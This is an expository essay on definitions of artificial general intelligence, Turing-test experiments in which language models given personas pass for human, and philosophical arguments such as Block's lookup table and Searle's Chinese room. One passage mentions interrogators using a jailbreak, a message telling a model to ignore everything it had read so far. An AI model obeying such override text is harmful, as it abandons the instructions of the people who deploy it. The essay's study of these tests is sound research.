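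*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes a definition of intelligence based on making good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments. Pei Wang, a contributor to the 2007 book, instead held that intelligence is the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. By his definition, AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, is not intelligent, because it needs unlimited computing power. Legg and Hutter replied to this kind of definition that if a rat had human problem-solving abilities, nobody would consider it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

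The scale's most serious gap, for deciding when AGI has arrived, is that it has no pass mark. Legg and Hutter could not say where humans would fall on it, and they wondered whether people, whose brains are specialised for human senses, might score no higher than some learning algorithms. Legg later changed his approach. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the reference machine a free parameter and said the most natural way to choose it was to look at human intelligence in the environment humans live in.

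### A job, a cup of coffee and a degree

Other researchers in the same community preferred tests that someone could run. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, lists four, ordered from what then seemed easiest to hardest. The first is a version of the Turing test in which a program has to fool half the judges in a half-hour conversation that includes sound and pictures. The other three, in order, test whether a robot can make coffee, earn a degree, and do the jobs that people do for pay.

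Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed the employment test in 2005 as a replacement for the Turing test. To pass, AI programs must have the potential to automate the jobs that people ordinarily do, whether or not any employer uses them. Nilsson argued for general-purpose systems rather than a separate program for each occupation. These systems would start with a modest set of built-in abilities and, like people, be able to learn any of thousands of jobs.

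Conversation alone would not be enough to pass Nilsson's employment test. In lecture slides comparing it with the Turing test, he gave a sample of jobs that includes receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, convention planner and housekeeping cleaner. A machine that could only converse might do much of the receptionist's job. But a convention planner also has to book the hall and find another if the roof leaks, and a cleaner has to do physical work.

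MIRI favoured Nilsson's test but saw that it was a little unfair, because probably no single person could pass the professional examinations for a long list of jobs. It replied that many unusually able people might pass them if they had a lifetime to train for each skill, and that a machine with general intelligence could train much faster. The test therefore compares a machine with what humans can do collectively rather than with what one person can do.

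The coffee test comes from Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who doubted in 2007 that any robot would ever make coffee in a house it had never seen before. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) set rules for the test. The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home whose owner has agreed to the test but has no special knowledge of robotics. It has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and what it needs to make coffee, make the coffee to the owner's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

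A system that could only talk could ask to come in, but it could not make the coffee. The robot needs language to explain why it has come and to understand an answer such as "the coffee's in that cabinet over there", but it doesn't have to pass for a person. It also has to plan, although only for a few minutes. Adams and colleagues thought the hard part was using all these abilities together when nobody has defined the problem in advance. For example, if the lid of the coffee maker is missing, the robot has to know that a drip pot works without its top but a percolator does not. Most ten-year-olds can manage the task after a little practice.

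Goertzel's robot student test comes closest to requiring a machine to plan a life. He said he would accept that AGI existed when a robot could enrol at a human university, take classes as people do and get its degree. The ability to converse would cover much of this, especially in a subject that consists of reading, seminars and essays, but it would not be enough by itself. A student must choose courses, meet deadlines and recover from a failed module over several years, and a chatbot does none of this when it answers examination questions that someone pastes in. A science degree also requires laboratory work.

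Adams and colleagues addressed duration explicitly. They adopted a list of features that the agents, tasks and surroundings in a proper test of AGI should have, including an agent whose existence is "long-term and continual" and task-relevant patterns that occur on several time scales. They also worried that builders could cheat with a "big switch statement", a collection of narrow programs with a selector that picks the right one for each task. Such a system could do well on a long list of tests, so they recommended broad families of tasks in surroundings that the builders had not seen beforehand.

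### OpenAI's charter

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are "highly autonomous" and do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. This definition resembles Nilsson's employment test, though OpenAI may not have had that test in mind.

The wording is stricter than Nilsson's in one way, since the systems have to do better than people, not just as well. It also requires autonomy, so an assistant that needed an instruction at every step would not qualify, however good its work. But the definition does not specify who sets the goals. A system could run a company's accounts for a year without supervision while pursuing only goals that its owners had chosen.

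The charter does not mention conversation, and a machine that could only converse would not meet its definition, because most paid work involves more than talking. A system could meet the definition through book-keeping, logistics and programming, without making a great discovery such as a cure for a disease. The definition also leaves out work that nobody pays for, which includes much of planning a life. For example, it does not cover helping the trainee nurse decide whether to move closer to his sick father.

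### Minimal and full AGI

Legg, by then chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, distinguished two kinds of AGI in a December 2025 interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he used "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" would cover the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. He placed superintelligence beyond full AGI. He put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI three to six years after it.

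The division into two terms removes an ambiguity in "human level". Few people ever develop a scientific theory, so it would be strange to say that a machine falls short of the human level because it has not developed one. But some people have, so a machine that could not would lack an ability that human minds can have.

Even the minimal version requires more than conversation. Most adults manage a budget, look for work and rearrange their plans when something goes wrong, which are all cognitive tasks by any ordinary definition. Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is harder to classify because it involves physical actions, such as pouring, as well as thinking.

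Legg's proposed test has two parts. The system must first pass a broad set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system then spend months looking for something that people can ordinarily do and it cannot. If they find nothing, it has passed. He had described a similar procedure to Patel, and conceded that the system might still have a weakness nobody had found. A search lasting some months also cannot directly show whether a system would keep a plan on course for three years.

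### The definitions side by side

The table lists what each definition or test requires under the three headings. "Exceptional achievement" means something that only a few individuals, or large groups of people, have managed.

| Definition or test | Conversation | Planning or autonomy | Exceptional achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud's paper, 1997 | Only where the work needs it | Yes, towards goals that others set | No |
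| Goertzel and Pennachin's book, 2007 | Passing for human is sufficient but not necessary | Yes, "autonomous self-control" | No |
| Universal intelligence, 2007 | One environment among infinitely many | Yes, wherever rewards come late | No threshold of any kind |
| Employment test, 2005 | Needed for many jobs | Yes, as the jobs demand | Not singled out |
| Coffee test, 2007 | Needed, without passing for human | Minutes of planning | No |
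| Robot student test, 2012 | Needed for classes | Years of study | No |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Not mentioned | Yes, "highly autonomous" | No, but better than people at most paid work |
| Minimal AGI, 2025 | As well as most people | As well as most people | No |
| Full AGI, 2025 | Full human range | Full human range | Yes |

Only the 2007 book gives any support for treating conversation as enough, and it accepts passing for human as a sign of AGI, not as its definition. Every row includes some form of planning or independent action, ranging from a few minutes in a kitchen to several years at a university, so requiring AGI to act and plan is not new. These texts give much less support for requiring exceptional achievement. Gubrud wanted a machine that could run a factory, Nilsson wanted one that could learn a job, and Goertzel would have accepted one that could graduate from university.

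## Has a machine passed for human in conversation?

There is good evidence that machines have passed for human in typed conversations of five and fifteen minutes with ordinary questioners. There is no comparable result for conversations that last hours, or for questioners who know how these systems work and try hard to identify them.

### From ELIZA to Eugene Goostman

The first well-known chatbot, ELIZA, dates from 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by applying hand-written rules to whatever the user typed, and some users thought it understood more than it did. In 1972, physicians read transcripts of conversations with people and with Parry, a program that imitated someone with paranoia, and had difficulty telling them apart.

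From 1991 the businessman Hugh Loebner funded a yearly contest, the Loebner Prize. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, report that its early rules differed greatly from Turing's. Jurors had to keep to one topic chosen by their conversational partner, and they ranked the contestants by how human they seemed instead of saying which were human. The best program each year won a bronze medal. Any program that convinced half the jury would win a silver medal and $25,000. The organisers first offered the top prize of $100,000 for passing a typed test, but later required a robot body as well, partly because some chatbots were getting better at the game without showing any capacity for thought. The contest stopped after 2019. Biever (2023), in *The easy intelligence tests that AI chatbots fail*, reports that Loebner had died and the money had run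 out.

In 2014 the University of Reading held a competition for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death and announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The organisers counted fooling 30% of the judges as a pass, but Copeland objected that year that Turing had given this figure as a forecast, not as a rule for passing. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving of odd replies.

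### The three-party study

The best evidence comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). The two cognitive scientists released their first results in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in May 2026 with a longer experiment added.

They had already run a simpler test in which each questioner talked to one partner and said whether it was human. Questioners judged GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to be human 54% of the time, but they judged real people to be human 67% of the time. Such scores are also hard to interpret, because a questioner who calls everybody human gives every machine a perfect score. In the new study, as in Turing's game, the questioner talked to a person and a machine at once and had to decide which was human.

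Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They preregistered the study, putting their hypotheses on public record beforehand so that they could not later choose ones to fit the data. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the questioner and four as the human witness. The questioner saw two chats side by side in what looked like an ordinary messaging service and could send messages of up to 300 characters. After five minutes at most, the questioner had to say which witness was human, how sure they were, and why. The software delayed the machines' replies according to message length so that speed would not give them away. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

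The machines were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the older GPT-4o, and ELIZA. In some games, Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa a persona prompt telling them to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the questioner picked it as the human.

| Machine | Persona prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
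|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | Does not apply | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fell from 73% to 36%. The shorter prompt still told it that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the questioner it was human, and gave it recent news and the instructions that human witnesses received. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what that required.

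Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't spoil the result, because every AI system needs some instructions, and a language model with none would reveal that it was an AI. Their argument seems right but incomplete, because they chose the character after trying five prompts and seven models, while the human witnesses had no coaching of this kind. The study shows that a language model can convincingly play a human once people have found a suitable character for it to play.

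### Why 50% is the mark

Every game has one winner, so the machine's win rate and the person's add up to 100%. If questioners can't tell the two witnesses apart, they can only guess, and over many games each witness will win about half. A 50% win rate is therefore the benchmark for indistinguishability in this design.

A little algebra shows what the lower scores mean. Suppose that questioners recognise the person in a fraction *p* of games and guess in the rest. Half of the guesses will be right, so the share of correct verdicts is

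`p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2`

Questioners facing ELIZA were right 77% of the time, so *p* is 0.54. On this simple model, they recognised the person in just over half the games and guessed in the rest. If they were right only 50% of the time, *p* would be zero. The 30% mark that the Reading organisers used would be far too easy here, because ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within three percentage points of it among the Prolific participants.

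GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of its 254 games, whereas random guessing would have given it about 127 wins. The questioners were right only 27% of the time, which would make *p* negative, and a fraction of games can't be negative. They therefore cannot have been guessing. They must have noticed differences between the model and the person and often mistaken them for signs that the model was human. Someone who always chose the witness the questioner rejected would have been right 73% of the time.

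In a strict sense, then, GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from people. Jones and Bergen raise this objection themselves and answer that if two real people competed, one would often seem more human than the other. They also suspect that the human witnesses might have matched the model if someone had told them to act like a slangy, introverted 19-year-old. The model's lead over the human witnesses doesn't matter for Turing's purposes, because he asked only whether the interrogator would be wrong often enough.

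The result for LLaMa is less certain. Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, but a small experiment can miss a real difference. LLaMa won 49 of 108 games against undergraduates, or 45%, with a margin of error of about nine points either way. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to address this problem. Questioners reliably identified it as a machine, so the experiment could at least detect a weak imitation.

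### What the questioners asked

In 61% of the games, the questioner made small talk, asking about the witness's day or job. In half of the games, the questioner asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% included questions on knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing used in his sample dialogue, and in 19% the questioner asked whether the witness was human.

Questioners did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had read so far. Few people tried either, and those who did may have been better questioners in general, so it isn't clear that the tricks themselves caused their success. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective, probably because the models' training text is full of people describing what it is like to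 be in love or to feel the wind on their face.

Questioners most often explained their verdicts by citing style (27%), such as a typing error, or the flow of the conversation (23%). Some just had a feeling. Verdicts based on what a witness didn't know tended to be more accurate, which makes passing harder for a language model because it has to hide much of what it knows. ELIZA's successes often came from people's expectations of AI. Some questioners judged it human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, and they thought an AI would be more polite.

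Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made participants more accurate. The undergraduates did somewhat better than the Prolific group, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about places to eat on campus, but most of them still judged GPT-4.5 to be the human.

### Fifteen minutes

Because five minutes is very little time to question two witnesses at once, Jones and Bergen ran a third preregistered experiment in which every game lasted fifteen minutes. It had 205 Prolific participants and 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. The median conversation with each witness had 22 messages.

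GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models passed again, though GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only marginally significant. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5 in most respects, but it scored well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 got with Prolific participants. The extra time may have helped the questioners, or GPT-5 may have been worse at this role. The experiment can't separate these effects because the time limit and the model changed together.

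### A stricter test with the opposite result

Temtsin and colleagues thought that earlier studies, including some by Jones and Bergen, had strayed from Turing's instructions. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, they ran the man-and-woman game and the machine version 37 times each, with no time limit and with GPT-4-Turbo as the machine. Like Copeland, they used the man's results as the standard for the machine's.

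Questioners identified the man in 16 of 37 games (43%) and the computer in 36 of 37 (97%), so GPT-4-Turbo failed badly. Because 43% is not significantly different from guessing, Temtsin and colleagues accept 50% as a simpler substitute for running the man-and-woman game. The two research groups therefore agree on the pass mark.

Time may not explain their opposite results. The Canterbury questioners did take longer, about 14 minutes on average to decide about the computer, and only 4 of all 74 games lasted five minutes or less. But the duration of a game had no significant effect on whether the questioner was right, and GPT-5 and LLaMa later passed for human in fifteen-minute tests. Temtsin and colleagues recommend a limit of between 14 and 23 minutes for tests that use the 50% mark, and the longer San Diego experiment falls just inside that range.

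The model and its instructions are more likely explanations. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and its prompt gave it a less helpful persona. The prompt told it to play a Canterbury student who answered in formal language, in at most two sentences, and often made grammatical mistakes, but few students chat both formally and ungrammatically. It also told the model to pause before answering, as if thinking and typing, but a language model can't control when its text appears on screen. If nothing else slowed the replies, their speed alone could have revealed that it was a machine.

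Temtsin and colleagues would probably answer that a machine should not need a carefully chosen character. They remark that the slangy young persona in one of Jones and Bergen's earlier studies strongly resembles Goostman, and suspect that the prompt was responsible for the pass. They have a point, but a persona that only excused poor answers could hardly explain a win rate of 73% in a direct contest with real people. The Canterbury result is good evidence that GPT-4-Turbo could not pass for human with that prompt, but weak evidence about later models. The natural way to test those would be to repeat the experiment with a later model and a better prompt.

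### Newer tests and better judges

Much of the work since then has varied the judges or the medium instead of lengthening the conversation. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), language models read pairs of dialogues and had to identify the one between two humans. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 78% of the time and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 about 76%, so the machines' side of a conversation still contains clues that a good enough judge can find. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests across six tasks, including conversation. The AI systems were coming close to convincing people that they were human, but even simple AI judges detected them better than human judges did.

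*Human or Machine?* (2026) found the order reversed in spoken dialogue, where human judges were right 73% of the time, while nine AI judges averaged 45% and the best reached 63%. People can evidently still hear signs of a machine in synthetic speech that they would miss in text, so passing a typed test doesn't mean a machine would pass in a telephone call.

In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people read group discussions like those on social media. They identified the human discussion 66% of the time when GPT-4o had written the artificial one, but only 56% of the time when the older and generally weaker Llama 3 70B had. Longer discussions were not significantly easier to judge, but these readers could not ask questions, and extra length helps more when judges can use it to follow up on earlier answers.

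No study published by early December 2026 appears to have combined a current model, expert questioners and sessions of an hour or more. Jones and Bergen would like to see longer sessions and questioners who specialise in AI or psychology. They also suggest rewarding questioners for correct verdicts and letting them practise with feedback, since people might learn to detect machines.

### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

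Detailed rules for a much harder test have existed since 2002. In Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), *Bet 1*, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. The $20,000 stake goes to the winner's chosen charity. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that encourages long-term thinking, administers the bet.

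Kurzweil (2002) set out the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*. Three judges each interview four candidates, a computer and three people, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, eight times as long as the longest San Diego games. A trial therefore takes 24 hours of questioning. The judges must not know the human candidates, even by reputation. All four candidates may invent their life stories, so a judge can't expose the computer just by showing that its past is fictional, and has to look for contradictions or answers that no person would give.

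The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the computer and the three people from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must also equal or exceed that of at least two of the people.

| Candidate | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Person 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
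| Person 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The computer's median of 3 ties with Person 2 and beats Person 3, so it meets the ranking condition. If Judges B and C also decided that it was human, it would pass the trial. The ranking condition makes it harder to pass narrowly, because a computer might convince two judges that it is human and still fail if both ranked it second from the bottom.

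Luck plays a large part in any one trial. If the computer were indistinguishable from the people and each judge picked one of the four candidates at random as the machine, two or more judges would still pick the computer about 16% of the time, and it could also fall short in the ranking. The rules require at least three trials in a session, which guarantees only nine verdicts on the computer, compared with 1,023 in Jones and Bergen's two five-minute San Diego experiments. A convincing test would need sessions as long as the bet's and closer to the number of games that Jones and Bergen ran.

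The rules also leave the choice of judges to a committee and do not require experts. Kurzweil has since said, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, that the judge should be fairly sophisticated about what computers can and can't do, and that even an average engineer might not be good enough.

The bet was still undecided in early December 2026, and neither side had announced a qualifying session. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reported that Kurzweil was unimpressed by Goostman after the announcement and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about the bet, and by October 2025 they gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance. At that time, Metaculus (2022) estimated that an AI would pass a separate "long, informed, adversarial" test in May 2029.

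Even the bet doesn't require the computer to remember anyone from one day to the next. People who meet online often write to each other again, and a machine that passes for human over two hours might fail when the same judge returns a week later. It would have to remember what it had said about itself, forget some of what the judge had said, as a person would, and have something to say about its week. If the woman selling the bicycle wrote a month later to ask how her buyer's knee was on the hills, a program with no record of the first conversation would have to pretend to remember it.

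## Does passing for human in conversation show general intelligence?

The questioners in San Diego had to identify the human witness, not rate the witnesses' abilities. Anyone who takes a machine's success in such a test as a sign of general intelligence must also argue that nothing could seem human for long without most of the abilities people have.

That argument can fail in two ways. The test may be too easy, in which case a machine can imitate people without sharing their abilities. It may also be irrelevant, because a machine can have those abilities without seeming human. For example, a system might be an excellent doctor, engineer and accountant but fail the test because it never loses its patience. More suspicious judges would help with the first problem but worsen the second, because they would more readily detect capable machines that don't act like people.

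Philosophers have mostly asked whether a machine that passes for human can think. Whether it is AGI depends on how much it can do and how well, so a serious objection to one claim may not count against the other.

### Why a probing conversation might be enough

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2004) complained in *Can Machines Think?*, an essay first published in 1985, that people "mis-imagine the test by orders of magnitude" and fail to see how much it demands. *Daniel Dennett, Brainchildren* (2010), a reader's review of a collection of his essays, summarises his reasoning that a machine could not sound intelligent without being intelligent, because an intelligent conversation draws on experience of the world, humour, a grasp of context and countless other things that people do without noticing.

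Suppose a questioner types, "My neighbour borrowed my ladder and brought it back with a cake. Now he wants to borrow my car. How big a cake should I expect?" To answer well, the witness needs some knowledge of ladders, cars and what neighbours owe each other, and has to see that the question is a joke. The questioner can then add that the neighbour is a terrible baker, or ask for a polite refusal that won't end the friendship. Because the questioner chooses the direction and each message calls on different knowledge or skills, a program with a stock of clever lines would soon run out of suitable replies.

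*The Turing Test* (French, 2000), a review of the test's first fifty years, describes an early exchange on this question. Gunderson objected that a machine that passes has a single skill, playing the imitation game, whereas thinking covers many. Stevenson answered that playing the game requires "a very large range of other properties". His answer is convincing if the questioner probes, because playing the game then requires many other skills, but it is much less convincing if the questioner only makes small talk.

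Critics often call the test behaviourist, meaning that it treats intelligence as nothing more than behaviour. Dennett, in *Turing's Brainchild*, preferred to call it scientific. He argued that thinking, whatever it is, ought to have effects that other people can observe, and that the test turns shaky judgments about those effects into a clear result, as a basketball net makes it clear whether a shot went in. However, French quotes him as saying that passing the test was "not a sensible research and development goal for serious AI".

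Dennett also thought it unlikely that any computer would ever pass. Someone who accepts both his argument and the San Diego results must conclude either that GPT-4.5 thinks or that it passed a different test from the one he was defending. The second conclusion is easier to support, because few of the questioners did any of the probing his argument depends on.

### Language as an "AGI-complete" task

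Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. According to Musser, they announced in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, because large language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Their argument does not depend on whether a judge mistakes the model for a person.

In 2026, Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task. He adapted the term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class of problems if a method for solving it could be used to solve all the others. A language model trains on one task, as a chess engine does, but predicting the next word takes knowledge of almost everything people write about. A model that can continue "She left the ice cream on the dashboard in July, and when she came back" has learned something about heat. Today's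 models can also use other software for tasks they do poorly, so he thinks language leads to ever broader abilities.

This argument better supports the breadth of the models' abilities than their level. Since Agüera y Arcas counts even the first large language models as general, he requires less for AGI than broad abilities at about the human level. A sceptic could accept all his facts about 2023 and still say that those models fell well short of that level.

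Ben Goertzel, who had been using GPT-6 Astra when Musser spoke to him, said that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he could not have done himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. The complaint about creativity counts against Astra, but the remark that it did only what he could do does not. If a machine can do whatever an experienced AI researcher asks of it as well as he could, it has met the human standard for that work.

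### The case in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, argues that it does. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Erika Johnson's account for UC San Diego, they look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within each. They do not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either, or a humanlike way of thinking, since the brain is only one possible design for intelligence.

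Their main argument is that we should judge whether machines understand in the same way we judge whether other people do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a news site for philosophers, quotes them as saying that we infer other people's understanding from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, rather than by looking inside their heads.

Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. A doctor who sees a fever, a rash and white spots inside a child's cheeks concludes that the child has measles, because nothing else explains all three as well. No single sign would settle it, but each adds to the case, and the doctor could still be wrong. Chen and colleagues likewise say that no single test is definitive but that evidence accumulates, and they sort that evidence into three tiers.

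| Tier | Evidence | Do current models meet it, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not needed, since few humans achieve them |

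Chen and colleagues put passing for human, including GPT-4.5's 73% result, in their lowest tier. Someone who thinks the Turing test is worthless could reject that tier and would still have to answer most of their argument. They mainly defend typed exchange as a medium for showing intelligence. Olympiad solutions and chemistry answers are typed, just as small talk is, but a marker can check whether they are right without anyone having to mistake the machine for a person.

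Chen and colleagues defend judging intelligence through conversation against the objection that intelligence needs a body. They argue that people would credit an alien who communicated only by radio with intelligence, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. In the comments at Daily Nous, Will Conner replied that Hawking was still an embodied human being who acted autonomously. (Whether intelligence needs autonomy is a separate dispute.) Daniel Story raised a harder objection, that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do but dismiss the demand for bodily skills as biased towards humans. They could answer that their definition requires only "almost all" of the cognitive tasks humans can do, or that controlling one's limbs is not a cognitive task, but either answer requires them to say which human abilities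 count.

In discussing language models' errors, Chen and colleagues point out that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. One commenter replied that a philosophy professor can say roughly which of their answers may be unreliable, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable. This is a fair objection to any claim of human-level depth. Examiners could test it by asking people and models how sure they are of each answer and comparing their confidence with their mistakes.

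*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, objects to the question itself. It describes intelligence as a mix of related abilities, and says current AI is intelligent in one sense but not in another. On this view, two people could agree about every tier in the table and still disagree about whether to call the result AGI. The objection does not refute Chen and colleagues, who admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

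### A machine that looks up its answers

The most famous argument against inferring intelligence from conversation is about a machine that nobody could build. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block asked readers to imagine a very large team of programmers listing every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

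The questioner types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The questioner types C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and they continue this way for an hour. Whatever the questioner types, the reply is sensible. But Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because it only matches strings of letters, and any clever pun it makes was thought of by one of the programmers.

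Block claimed only that the way a system produces its replies can disqualify it from being intelligent. He did not require a machine to work as we do. If we met Martians who wrote good journal articles and enjoyed our films, he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds processed information differently. He also did not think that a machine's designers automatically deserve the credit for what it does. A machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as children do even though their parents helped to produce it.

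He compared the lookup machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once. The man copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so the grandmasters are playing each other. He may win one of the games, but nobody who knew his method would call him a good player.

### How large the table would have to be

An obvious reply is that such a table could not exist. Suppose the questioner's first message is 50 words long and each word can be any of 10,000. There are 10,000 choices for the first word, 10,000 for the second, and so on, which gives

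`10,000^50 = (10^4)^50 = 10^200`

possible messages. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If every atom could store one reply, the table would cover one message in 10^120. And the right reply to a second message depends on the first, so two such messages already require 10^400 entries.

Most of these messages would be gibberish, and leaving them out makes the table much smaller. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10^50 messages of 50 words, or about one for every atom in the Earth. Block considered a similar estimate in which there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's test takes about 100 of them, which makes 10^1500 conversations. He noted that a smaller version would store a single reply to each thing the questioner might type. Only the questioner's 50 sentences would then multiply the possibilities, so the table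 would need about 10^750 branches, which is still far too many to store.

French also argued that the machine could not answer questions about invented words, such as whether "splugpud" sounds pretty. But Block's list covers everything that a person could type in an hour, including made-up words. They make the table larger, but the machine can still answer.

Block accepted that his machine was probably impossible to build, though he suggested that if matter were infinitely divisible, electron-sized creatures might do the recording. He said he needed only logical possibility. Even an imaginary machine that could converse sensibly without being intelligent would refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity for sensible conversation.

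Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, granted that a machine could in principle pass with memorised answers and asked how much this matters in practice. He borrowed the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which one party convinces another of something by answering a series of unpredictable questions. Any one right answer could be luck, but the chance that all of them are lucky soon becomes negligible as the questions continue. If we also assume that no machine can store an exponentially large table of answers, a machine that keeps answering well cannot have memorised them.

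A machine is less likely to do well by luck on a longer test. If a machine can correctly answer exactly half of all possible questions and is asked four at random, it will get at least three-quarters of them right about 31% of the time. With eleven questions, the chance falls to about 3%, and with a hundred, it is below one in a million. A questioner asks roughly four questions in a five-minute chat and eleven in the fifteen-minute games.

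Shieber's reassurance is incomplete because real questioners don't choose their questions at random. They ask common ones, such as how your day was and what you do for a living, so a modest table of answers could cover much of an ordinary chat. Block proposed a hybrid that combined a small number of prepared conversations with some of ELIZA's tricks. He thought it might do as well as most people, who misread questions, get bored and wander off the subject.

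Text produced without thought also tends to lose coherence as it gets longer. A commenter on *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described writing stories by typing a few words into Google, taking the next word from the results and searching again. The sentences rarely stayed coherent for much longer than the length of the search phrase.

### What the table proves

The philosopher Tim Maudlin used the lookup table against Chen and colleagues in the comments at Daily Nous. When another commenter asked whether any performance could be good enough to count as intelligence on its own, he said no and gave the table as his reason. He called its impossible size "beside the point" because the example makes a conceptual point. He argued that once we know an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, how large it must be is an open question. In his view, language models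 now show that such a system can be much smaller than the universe.

Maudlin is right that sensible conversation and intelligence are different things, and no calculation about atoms can change that. But in his remark about language models he assumes that they are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. The table doesn't support that assumption, because a language model can't be a table of this kind. LLaMa-3.1-405B has about 405 billion adjustable settings, far too few to hold a separate reply to each of 10^50 messages. It must work out most of its replies somehow, and to decide whether its way of doing so deserves to be called intelligent, we have to look at language models rather than an imaginary table.

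A comparison from Shieber explains why the two sides exasperate each other. Some people think intelligence is like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a boy can cough convincingly without being ill. Others think it is like fluency in Italian. If Pietro has spoken perfect Italian with you for an hour, it would be silly to say he is faking his fluency. Shieber claimed only to have defeated Block's argument, and left open whether another argument against the test might succeed.

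The comparison with fluency fits AGI better, because AGI is about ability. But the table contains only what its programmers could think of, so it would have no answer to a problem they could not solve. An examiner would discover this by setting problems that have no known solution but whose answers can be checked.

### The Chinese room

John Searle's 1980 argument uses a man following rules instead of a table. The man knows no Chinese and sits in a closed room. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the symbols in a rule book, copies out the symbols the rules call for and passes them back. The answers seem perfect to the people outside, but the man understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer running a program does not understand language either, however well it converses.

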